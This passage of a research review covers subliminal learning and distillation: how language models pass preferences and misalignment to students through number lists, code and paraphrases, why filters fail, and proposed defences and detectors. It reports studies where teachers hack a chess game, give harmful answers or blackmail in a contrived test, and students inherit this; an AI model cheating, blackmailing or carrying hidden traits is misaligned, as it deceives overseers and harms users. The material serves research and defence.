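The proposed remedy is to train on several answers per question. In linear regression, averaging *k* noisy teacher answers divides the variance of the target by *k*. With the language models, training on five answers instead of one raised the students' similarity to the correct answers from 0.319 to 0.353, and to 0.365 with averaging or with weights based on each model's variance. The match between the teacher's and students' noise, measured by R² (1 for a perfect match), rose from 0.071 to at most 0.152. A model fine-tuned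 without distillation scored 0.151, so on this measure the remedy did no better than having no teacher. The variance between students rose from 0.015 to 0.017.

### Which disagreements a student can learn from

On-policy distillation corrects the student at every token, but some corrections help more than others. In *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which ones would help. The student writes different text each time, so comparing whole answers from before and after training wouldn't isolate the change at a single token. They therefore saved 300 passages of the student's text and scored the same 57,600 tokens before and after training. A token's gain is the drop in forward KL from teacher to student at that token.

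They then split each disagreement into a learnable part and an incompatible part, based on how much of the teacher's probability falls on tokens already among the student's 16 most likely. Let C be this share and D the size of the disagreement, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The learnable part is D · C and the incompatible part is D · (1 − C). For a disagreement of 0.8, the learnable part is 0.72 if C is 0.9, but only 0.08 if C is 0.1.

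Learnable disagreement predicted the gain about twice as strongly as incompatible disagreement, with standardized coefficients of 0.086 and 0.043. Both coefficients are positive, so the term "incompatible" is too strong, as the student also moved toward the teacher in those cases, though less.

Wang and colleagues also trained students on just the 10% of tokens with the most learnable disagreement. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

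| Teacher and student | Before distillation | All tokens | Most learnable 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion to 1.7 billion | 40.77 | 42.37 | 44.89 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion to 4 billion | 52.98 | 53.71 | 56.87 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion to 4 billion | 52.98 | 54.64 | 54.65 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion to Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 29.98 | 28.76 | 30.62 |

Training on the selected tokens helped in two pairs and made no difference in the third, where teacher and student come from different model families. In that pair, training on all tokens left the student worse than before. The researchers evaluated one trained model per setting five times, so the scores don't reflect how much results vary between training runs. Another selection rule, based on uncertainty and disagreement, scored 56.81 in the second pair, which is effectively a tie.

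*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) offers a reason why distillation is harder when the teacher and student come from different model families. When the teacher is a further-trained version of the student's own base model, the student writes text that is likely under the teacher. When the models are unrelated, the student often writes tokens that the teacher gives very low probability, and the teacher's guidance on such text is less reliable. A teacher's whole solutions can pose a similar problem, since a student may be unable to use a solution even if it is correct. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) therefore tests whether the student can finish a teacher's correct solution from partway through.

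Selecting tokens this way makes sense for raising benchmark scores, but it works against fidelity. The skipped tokens include those where the teacher would write something the student gives almost no probability, so the student gets no direct correction where it differs most from its teacher.

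## Unintended traits that language models inherit

The imitation models trained on ChatGPT's conversations picked up its tone and refusals from text that plainly showed both. A developer who didn't want the refusals could have filtered them out before training. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering isn't always enough. They changed language models' favorite animals by training the models on lists of numbers. They use the term subliminal learning for cases where a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

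### Numbers from a teacher that prefers owls

The main experiment has five steps.

1. The researchers give a language model a trait, usually through a system prompt, which is an instruction placed ahead of every conversation. The prompt might tell the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
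3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student about the trait in many different ways, for example "Name your favorite animal using only one word", and count how often it names the owl.

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students trained on number lists named their teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The rate was 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favorite. The control matters because training on thousands of number lists could by itself shift a model's answers about animals. The two students differ only in their teacher, as in Stanton and colleagues' strictest design.

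Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, a model that gave harmful answers after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to open-ended questions.

Number lists are unusual training data, so the researchers repeated the experiment with computer code and step-by-step solutions to math problems, both of which developers use to train real models. The researchers kept a misaligned teacher's solution only if it reached the right answer through reasoning that looked harmless. Students trained on these solutions became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

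The researchers checked whether the filter had left traces of the owls in the data, which could explain the results. They asked language models to classify the data, showed a model the data as examples in its prompt, and read many samples themselves, but none of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Training a Qwen student on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher also did not transfer the trait, so the effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched models.

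### How well the effect holds up

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for their GPT-4.1 experiments. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) therefore used three models that anyone can download. They tested preferences for ten animals and trained each student on 10,000 filtered lists. Subliminal learning was strong in Qwen2.5, weaker in Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent in the European model Ministral. But Qwen students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did.

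The researchers also tested preferences for actors and politicians. In the most extreme case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and a student whose teacher preferred Trump named him in about 78%. They report that preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals, but they measured strength by the log-odds ratio, which depends heavily on the starting rate. On that scale, a rise from 0.06% to 0.7% counts about the same as a rise from 12% to 60%. A trait that the control student almost never shows can therefore appear to pass very strongly.

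Lists of chess moves also carried preferences, though less strongly than numbers did. One-digit numbers carried the preference better than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite because shorter numbers leave less room for a hidden signal.

Training on a teacher's numbers can affect more than the target preference. When asked for a favorite animal, Qwen gave a proper answer 99% of the time before training and about 50% after training on an animal-loving teacher's numbers. Many of the other answers described an attachment to an animal, but not in the requested form. The drop in proper answers makes the measured rates harder to interpret.

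The effect also depends on how the student trains. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by keeping a model's weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer in Qwen rose and then fell as the rank increased. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and never occurred for dolphins. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer with all the weights trained, though its teachers acquired their traits in a different way. "Artifact" is therefore probably too strong, but the ordinary version of the effect is clearly fragile.

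Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, and varied the neutral system prompt in training and in testing. The table for rank 32 gives the percentage of answers that name a wolf. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
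| A ChatGPT version of it | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

In every column, the student tested with its own training prompt names the wolf most often. The other two students score about the same as each other, so their training on wolf data seems to have had little effect under an unfamiliar prompt. Changing a few words can be enough to weaken the trait, since the Qwen and ChatGPT prompts differ only in the names of the model and the company. This dependence on the prompt limits the harm an inherited trait can do, but a tester who uses a different prompt could miss a trait that users would see constantly.

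### Related traits and opposite attitudes

Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can miss a change too. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often answered "wolverine", which their count ignored. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured such effects systematically. For each teacher trait z and each possible answer z′, they computed

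SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [p_after(z′) / p_before(z′)]

where p_before and p_after are the model's probabilities of giving that answer before and after training. Suppose a teacher prefers emerald. If training raises the student's probability of "emerald" from 0.1% to 0.3%, that entry is log 3, or 1.1. If it raises "green" from 2% to 10%, that entry is log 5, or 1.6, and green has gained more than the teacher's own color.

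These matrices cover 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colors, across five open models and data that included numbers, random tokens, chemical symbols, math solutions and code. In all 30 settings, traits related to the teacher's, such as colors of a similar hue, gained more than unrelated ones. Some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait in 678 of 900 cases, but the teacher's trait came first in the other 222, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

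One of the five models was Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues had found no subliminal learning. The two results are compatible. A probability can rise several-fold and still be too low to change the model's usual answer, so counting answers can miss the increase.

A student can also inherit its teacher's topic without the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers generated by teachers that had been told either to love cats or to hate them. Students named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers when the teacher loved cats and 39% when it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. Two of the three students whose teachers hated cats almost never named a cat as an animal they hate, while the third did so 60% of the time. Students did inherit the teacher's attitude to the color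 crimson, naming it as their favorite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. The inherited trait is therefore hard to predict, even for someone who knows the teacher well.

### From numbers to pictures

Two studies from November 2026 looked for the effect in models that handle images as well as text. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, trained a teacher to pick pictures of one animal over others. They then had it count colored shapes in drawings and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. A control teacher saw the same animal pictures in training but had no consistent preference. They kept only the drawings for which both teachers answered correctly, so the two students' training data contained identical images and differed only in the numbers.

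In a test with six pictures to choose from, students of the biased teacher picked its favorite animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students. Preferences for facial features, such as beards or glasses, also passed to students in some cases. Even when the teacher and both students picked the same picture, the biased teacher's student explained its choice in words closer to the teacher's than the control student did. The effect varied with the model and the preference, and was much smaller than the 48-point effect in the original experiment.

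Amjith and colleagues trained students only on lists of numbers, then tested whether their internal representations of unrelated pictures had moved toward those of pictures showing the teacher's trait, such as cats. The representations moved toward the trait in 53 of 56 students, but mostly by small amounts. For animals and colors, the average shift was 5.4% of the distance between the representations of pictures of the trait and those of pictures of similar things. With a tenth of the training data, it was 0.8%.

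The students were also put into Qwen-Image, an image generator that uses a language model to process its prompts. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", a student of a cat-loving teacher raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 points. Colors, patterns and art styles changed by less than 2 points on average, even though the students' internal representations had also shifted toward those traits. An internal shift toward a trait is therefore weak evidence that the trait will appear in the model's output.

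### Skills and cheating

A favorite animal is a simple trait that a short prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more difficult abilities also pass through unrelated text. They trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to spelling. A student trained on those answers reached 44.1% on letter counting, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests. When both teacher and student were trained through a narrower set of weights, the student reached 59.8%.

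The hardest skill was predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which no language model could have seen before. The researchers scored this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The teacher scored 0.92. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text scored 0.00, though it learned to answer in the right format, four whole numbers. A student that also had the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula.

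Dubiński and colleagues also tested a tendency to cheat. Their teacher played chess against a strong program that it could beat only by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board, and it tried to hack in every game. Students trained on number lists from this teacher, again with its probabilities, tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the tendency. A tendency to cheat is closer to what worries alignment researchers than a liking for owls, because it changes what a model does when it acts on its own. Traits that someone deliberately plants in a teacher can also survive data filtering.

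### Quirks that pass between Gemini models

The experiments so far start with a trait that researchers chose. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research post from June 2026, starts with habits that Gemini models already had. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training a model on example answers, in this case answers written by another model. The researchers studied three habits:

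- Date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarizes documents from that year.
- Blackmail in a contrived test that gives the model an opportunity for it.
- Expressions of distress when a user keeps telling the model that it is wrong.

To find where date confusion, blackmail and distress came from in Gemini 3 Flash, researchers took a version of the model from earlier in training and fine-tuned it several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the model that wrote the answers. Date confusion and blackmail appeared in the student when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely didn't when they came from Kimi, GLM or the models behind the open Olmo dataset. Distress depended more on the choice of prompts than on which model answered them.

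The researchers then looked for the answers responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play.

| Answers to the singled-out prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student have the habit? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo dataset's | Yes |
| Olmo dataset's | Gemini's | No |
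| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes, almost as before |

The last row shows why filtering fails. Deleting Gemini's answers about dates leaves the student with no examples of how to handle dates, so it relies on Gemini's other answers. Replacing the date answers gives the student examples of different behavior. The researchers don't know exactly how the remaining answers carry the habit. Some may contain milder versions that a filter doesn't catch, or the answers together may suggest a kind of assistant that would have such a habit.

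The researchers regard these results as evidence against subliminal learning in this case, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights and the data, unlike number lists, are full of meaning. Students also showed less date confusion than Gemini 3.1 Pro but more blackmail, so the strength of the habits didn't carry over in a simple way. Traits can therefore get past a filter in at least two ways, and ruling out subliminal learning doesn't make the filter safe.

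Replacement requires a second teacher without the trait, and someone has to guess which prompts matter. The relevant prompts were easy to guess for dates but less obvious for blackmail, where Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused were enough to increase the behavior.

### Paraphrasing, changing the teacher and restraining the student

Paraphrasing, which seems a natural way to remove a signal that isn't in the meaning of the text, can itself pass on a trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) showed this in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* by having animal-loving teachers reword 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as software updates and microscopes. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only the most faithful, discarding any that mentioned the animal. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 points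 more often than students of a neutral paraphraser. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, about 2 points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased insults to dolphins. Students trained on these paraphrases still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than control students. So it matters to developers which model rewrites the training data.

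In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the prompts in the training data but did not change the teacher's answers. The student still picked up the teacher's preference in many settings. Neither study tested having an unbiased model reword a biased teacher's answers, which would be the more promising approach.

Changing the teacher works better when it is possible. Besides the swap in the Gemini experiments, a developer can use a teacher unrelated to the student, since the numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had no reliable effect on Qwen. An unrelated teacher can still pass on traits through the meaning of its text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing a single direction from the teacher's internal activity while it writes the data prevents the subliminal transfer. This requires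 knowing which trait to remove, and a developer who knows that can also test the student for it.

Yanagisawa and colleagues' own remedy acts on the student. They add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

L = CE(teacher's text, student) + λ · KL(original model ‖ student)

The weight λ is 1 during the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to 0 by the end of the third. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points, averaged over five models. The first two columns show the probability of naming the target animal, averaged over all of training.

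| Student's training | Animal, after number lists | Animal, after math solutions | Score on school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral teacher | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Animal-loving teacher | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Animal-loving teacher, with penalty | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

On average, the penalty removed most of the preference with little loss in math, and applying it early worked better than applying it late. But results varied by model. With the penalty, Llama's gain in math fell from 34.8 to 27.5 points, and Gemma kept about a third of its 13-point shift toward the target animals. Freezing some of the model's layers was less consistent, because it only partly reduced the preference and the loss in math grew as the researchers froze more layers.

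Unlike most of the others, this defence has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of the trait. But the penalty limits the learning of skills as well as traits, so it reduces the student's fidelity in general. It worked here because the student could learn most of the math with little drift from the original model, which may not be possible when the student has a lot to learn from its teacher.

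### Recovering the trait from the data

The signal in the numbers is hard to detect with simple statistics. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from a neutral teacher's. Given one list from each, it would correctly pick the panda-loving teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses the original language model as the detector, searching for the system prompt that makes the model most likely to produce the data. In principle, that is the teacher's own prompt, for the same reason that a perfect copy has the lowest distillation loss.

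Searching all possible prompts is impractical, so the SALVE method first uses gradient descent to find a list of 128 vectors that works well in place of a system prompt. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words and builds up the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that make the data most likely.

On Qwen students' number data for cats, dogs, eagles and owls, the prompt SALVE recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best earlier method named it in 7 runs, and the seven other methods tested never did. For one cat dataset, SALVE's prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The model's loss on the data averaged 0.523 with no prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's real prompt and 0.437 with SALVE's, so SALVE's prompt achieved about three-quarters of the real prompt's reduction in loss.

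SALVE also recovered the trait from some datasets that had not changed the student, and the student picked up the trait from them once its training was changed. Data can therefore carry a trait even when the student seems unaffected. When Hu and colleagues mixed the number lists with unrelated data, SALVE identified the trait whenever the mixture still changed the student's behavior. It was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a change to its internal activity rather than a prompt. The method needs access to the model's weights, and its guarantee covers only prompted teachers.

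Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for an unknown trait in the students' weights. They have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, train a separate copy of the original model on each, and record how its weights change. They assume the trait changes the weights by about the same amount every time, while useful skills change them by very different amounts. They therefore divide the average change in each direction by how much that change varies between datasets.

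Suppose three datasets change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 units in the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 units in the direction of some skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, and the variances are 0.02 and 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the trait's value is now almost 90 times the skill's.

A developer can then exaggerate the direction to see what it does, such as making the model bring up owls in unrelated conversations, and remove it if the trait is unwanted. The researchers report that this method identifies animal preferences in Qwen without any hint of which animal to look for, and suppresses them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The calculation returns a direction whether or not there is a hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It could also miss a trait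 that helps with the tasks. Egan and colleagues think such traits are unlikely, but a tendency to cheat on tests could be missed if the tasks rewarded passing them.

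## Why unrelated data can carry a trait

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, students came to prefer owls after training on number lists that had no visible connection to owls. Part of the explanation is a short algebraic result that applies to any neural network trained by gradient descent. If the student and teacher start from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly since, a small step that makes the student imitate the teacher also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the training data are about.

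### The algebra of one step

Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single training step. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, derived the step in the form used here. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and *d* the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + *d*. For some input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights at θ₀. It has a row for each output and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. Since *d* is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about

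teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ Jd

Suppose the student trains to reduce half the squared difference. With learning rate η, gradient descent changes its weights by

step = η · Jᵀ(teacher's outputs − student's outputs) ≈ η · JᵀJd

The inner product of this step with *d* is

dᵀ(η · JᵀJd) = η · ‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The inner product is zero only if Jd is zero, which means the teacher's change had no effect on its outputs for that input. The argument doesn't depend on what the input contains. With soft labels and cross-entropy, a matrix that depends on the output probabilities appears between Jᵀ and J, but the inner product still can't be negative.

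The theorem implies that the student moves toward the teacher's trait, and not only its weights, if the teacher's change was itself one small gradient step on some loss, such as one that falls as the model's liking for owls grows. Then *d* points in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, so a small student step with a positive inner product with *d* lowers it too.

A network with two weights shows why this condition is needed. Its output on a noise input rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and by 2 for each unit increase in the second, so J = (1, 2). Its trait score rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second.

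| | Teacher after one step on the trait | Teacher after longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's change, *d* | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Change in teacher's trait score | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Change in teacher's noise output, Jd | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Student's step (η = 0.1) | (−0.01, −0.02) | (0.05, 0.10) |
| Inner product of step and *d* | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Change in student's trait score | +0.01 | −0.05 |

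Both students move toward their teachers, but the second student's trait score falls. Real teachers usually train for many steps, so we can't tell from algebra alone whether their students will pick up the trait.

The argument also assumes that the student takes one small step of plain gradient descent and that the teacher has stayed close to the starting weights they share. In Madl's small networks, the cosine between the student's actual first step and the predicted one (1 if they point the same way) fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as teachers moved farther from those weights. A teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt doesn't fit the argument exactly, because its weights are identical to the student's and *d* is zero. The argument extends to such a teacher only if the prompt changes the outputs in roughly the way a small change in weights would.

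### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small classifier of handwritten digits. It had one logit per digit and a few auxiliary logits with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits using only the digit logits, but the auxiliary logits also changed because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights and learned only to match the teacher's auxiliary logits on images of random noise. Although its training included no handwritten digits or digit logits, the student classified digits well above chance.

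Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with one hidden layer and varied the student.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same start, no distillation | 8.4% |
| Same start, only auxiliary output weights trained | 8.4% |
| Same start, only hidden layer trained | 73.1% |

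The knowledge evidently passes through the hidden layer, which both sets of outputs share. The student's digit output weights never change, so they can only work if the teacher's digit output weights stayed close to their starting values.

The student also learns its own teacher's mapping, not digit recognition in general. When Madl trained teachers on digits with scrambled labels, students trained on noise learned the scrambled labels. How much a student learns depends on the noise. Before training any students, Madl computed the cosine between a student's first step and *d* for 54 kinds of noise. These cosines had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the students' eventual accuracy. Madl had expected little transfer from one further kind, a fine-grained noise. Its cosine was only 0.056, but this predicted an accuracy of 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%.

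### Many weak pushes

A cosine of 0.056 means the first step is nearly perpendicular to the teacher's direction. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether this weak alignment continues after the first step, when the theorem no longer applies. In 100 runs of the digit experiment with three auxiliary logits, students averaged 55% accuracy, ranging from 26% to 76%. The cosine between the gradient of the distillation loss and the gradient of the loss on real digits was positive on 78% of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075.

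They then removed from each distillation step any component that would have lowered the loss on digits. Accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, but the student matched the auxiliary logits as well as before. The fall in accuracy was almost guaranteed, since the student could no longer take a step that helped with digits. The unchanged match is more informative, because it shows that the student didn't need those components to match its teacher and had learned digits as a by-product.

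Kitkana and Arora also tried Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the original model. It slowed digit learning at first, but learning sped up as the penalty faded, and students still reached 49%.

Li and colleagues' analysis explains how such weak pushes can add up. They traced how a training step on a noise image changes the student's digit logits for a real digit. In the simplest case, where teacher and student each take one step, the change is

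ηη′ · MMᵀ · g

where η and η′ are the two learning rates and g is the change in the digit logits that would lower the teacher's loss fastest. M measures how strongly the noise image and the digit image are linked through the hidden layers. A matrix of the form MMᵀ can't reverse a direction, so the digit logits never move against g.

Over many training steps, the change has three parts. The first has the form given above, the second arises because the network's derivatives drift during training, and the third comes from the teacher's training on other images. Li and colleagues argue that the first accumulates while the other two behave like noise and average out. They assume this averaging without proving it, but their measurements are consistent with it. The student's steps were noisy but leaned consistently toward the right answers when it had the same starting weights as the teacher, and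 hardly leaned that way when it didn't.

The analysis also predicts that more auxiliary outputs should help up to a point, and that varied inputs should work better than narrow ones. Accuracy did rise sharply between one and ten auxiliary outputs and levelled off at about 83%. Random noise worked better than real digits, and constant images hardly worked at all. In a similar test with a cat-loving Qwen teacher, students named cats in 90.8% of answers after training on number lists, 63.1% after gibberish and 34.3% after answers to medical questions, compared with 3.2% without the bias. Li and colleagues think medical text activates fewer of the model's internal features. Another plausible explanation is that a medical question leaves a teacher much less freedom than a request for random numbers, so its preference may affect fewer words.

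### Which tokens carry the signal

In a language model, the tokens for numbers and animals share one output layer, with no separate auxiliary outputs. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed that this sharing explains subliminal learning. A model has far more tokens than internal dimensions, so the output weights of unrelated tokens must overlap, and raising the probability of one token can raise another's. If a number is linked to "owl" in this way, a student that learns to write the number also learns to favor owls.

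The proposal implies that the trait should disappear if students train only on numbers without such ties. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that Simon Schrodi and colleagues found the trait persisted. Their explanation, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is that most of the signal lies in "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues report in *Learning Through Noise* (2026) that these make up about 5% of the tokens. Nief and colleagues report that leaving divergence tokens out of the training loss eliminated the effect.

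This fits the one-step algebra. On tokens where a biased and an unbiased teacher would make the same prediction, Jd is close to zero, so training barely moves the student toward the trait. The finding shows which few tokens carry the signal, but not why learning them makes a student like owls.

Overlapping output weights matter in some settings. Madl fine-tuned a teacher to favor a particular word, such as "seven", and left that word out of the student's loss. The student's probability for it still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5, because the student learned to favor neighboring words such as "eight" and "nine". When Madl edited the word's output weights to remove their overlap with its neighbors', the probability fell below 0.001. An equally large edit in random directions had no effect.

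That training signal is related to the trait, since "eight" has an obvious connection to "seven". In a version closer to the usual number experiments, where the trait was a favorite digit, the student's probability for it rose only to 0.017. Madl doesn't argue that overlap is the main way traits pass to students in such experiments. A tendency to agree with users passed differently, mostly through the model's inner layers, and students acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency even though the loss left out the words for agreeing and correcting.

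### A steering vector or a random network

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior in a particular way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

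Several experiments support this. Researchers estimated the vector by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with and without the cat prompt. When they added this vector to an unprompted model, the numbers it wrote passed on the preference. Training on the cat data also shifted students' activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector. Undoing this shift removed more than half of the students' preference, so the shift accounts for much of the effect but not all.

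The account predicts that a trait will pass to the student only if adding its vector directly to a model produces the behavior. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the rank correlation between steering success and transmission was 0.75, and the four animals that steering never produced didn't pass at all. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports a similar correlation in other models, but it disappeared after controlling for how strongly the teacher held the preference. Steering success may therefore mostly reflect how well the teacher learned the trait.

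A prompt about owls must change which numbers the teacher writes, or the student would have nothing to learn from them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) considers two possible causes of this change. It could come from meaningful associations, as when a cat-loving model writes more nines because cats have nine lives. It could also come from accidental connections among the weights, in which case the teacher acts like a random network and each prompt shifts its numbers arbitrarily. A student with the same weights has the same accidental connections, so training on the shifted numbers can give it the trait.

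To test whether meaningful or accidental associations carry the preference, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should drown out meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. The students' gain in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, which supports the accidental explanation. However, Hadley and Gultepe tried only one way of adding noise, and they point out that a model's sensitivity to added noise doesn't prove that accidental associations are responsible in the original model.

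They also tested the steering account. When a steering vector gave the teacher its preference, the student learned that vector, and the student's activations matched the vector most closely at the layer where the researchers had added it to the teacher. When a system prompt gave the teacher the same preference, the student learned the preference but not the vector. They also froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector on the data. This worked very well with numbers from steered teachers and failed with numbers from prompted ones.

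These results conflict with the steering account, which rests mainly on prompted teachers. The choice of vector may explain some of the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe compared their students with a vector derived from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while the steering researchers measured the shift caused by the cat-loving prompt itself. Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a vector on the prompted data, which is harder to reconcile with the steering account, although the two groups used different models and Hadley and Gultepe tried only one layer in each.

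Nief and colleagues' experiments suggest why one constant vector might not be enough. They trained students with LoRA and then switched the added weights on for some tokens and off for others. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when the weights were active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and almost none remained when they were active everywhere else. The student seems to learn a shift that familiar text triggers, which would also explain why changing the system prompt can make the trait disappear.

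Zhao and Zhong found that traits related to the teacher's gained more than unrelated ones, which the random-network account has difficulty explaining. Hadley and Gultepe expect no resemblance between the numbers of lion-loving and tiger-loving teachers, and they expect a slightly wrong reconstruction to be no more likely to land on a similar animal than on any other. Both could be right if the accidental connections lead training to a region of the model's internal concepts where similar animals and colors lie close together. This is a guess, but a fully random mapping from traits to data and back would be hard to reconcile with the gains in related traits.

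### Drift along a trait direction

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how the signal builds up during training. For each response in the teacher's data, they measured a preference gap:

G = log P(response | biased prompt) − average of log P(response | neutral prompt)

A list of numbers that the owl prompt makes 20% more likely has a gap of log 1.2, or 0.18. Some lists have negative gaps, but the average gap over the teacher's own output can't be negative, because it equals the average KL divergence from the biased teacher to its neutral versions.

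Liu and colleagues propose that each response pushes the student along a fixed "trait direction" by an amount proportional to its gap, plus noise. The student drifts toward the trait if the sum of the pushes exceeds the noise. This describes the drift more than it explains it, but it predicts that single steps will look almost random while long runs show a clear trend. For individual responses, the gap had a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27 with the effect of one training step. When the researchers sorted responses into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation between the groups' average gap and the students' drift was 0.77 to 0.85. Part of that difference comes from averaging, which removes most of the noise in individual responses.

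The link from drift to behavior depended on the model. Qwen students trained on the responses with the largest gaps acquired the owl preference far more often than those trained on the rest, while in Llama only the top group had an advantage. An intervention gives better evidence that drift causes the trait. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that applied only when the student moved too far along the trait direction, and the share of harmful responses from students trained on a malicious teacher's numbers fell from 29.6% to 6.5%. They had to know the trait in advance to build the penalty.

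### A preference without a teacher

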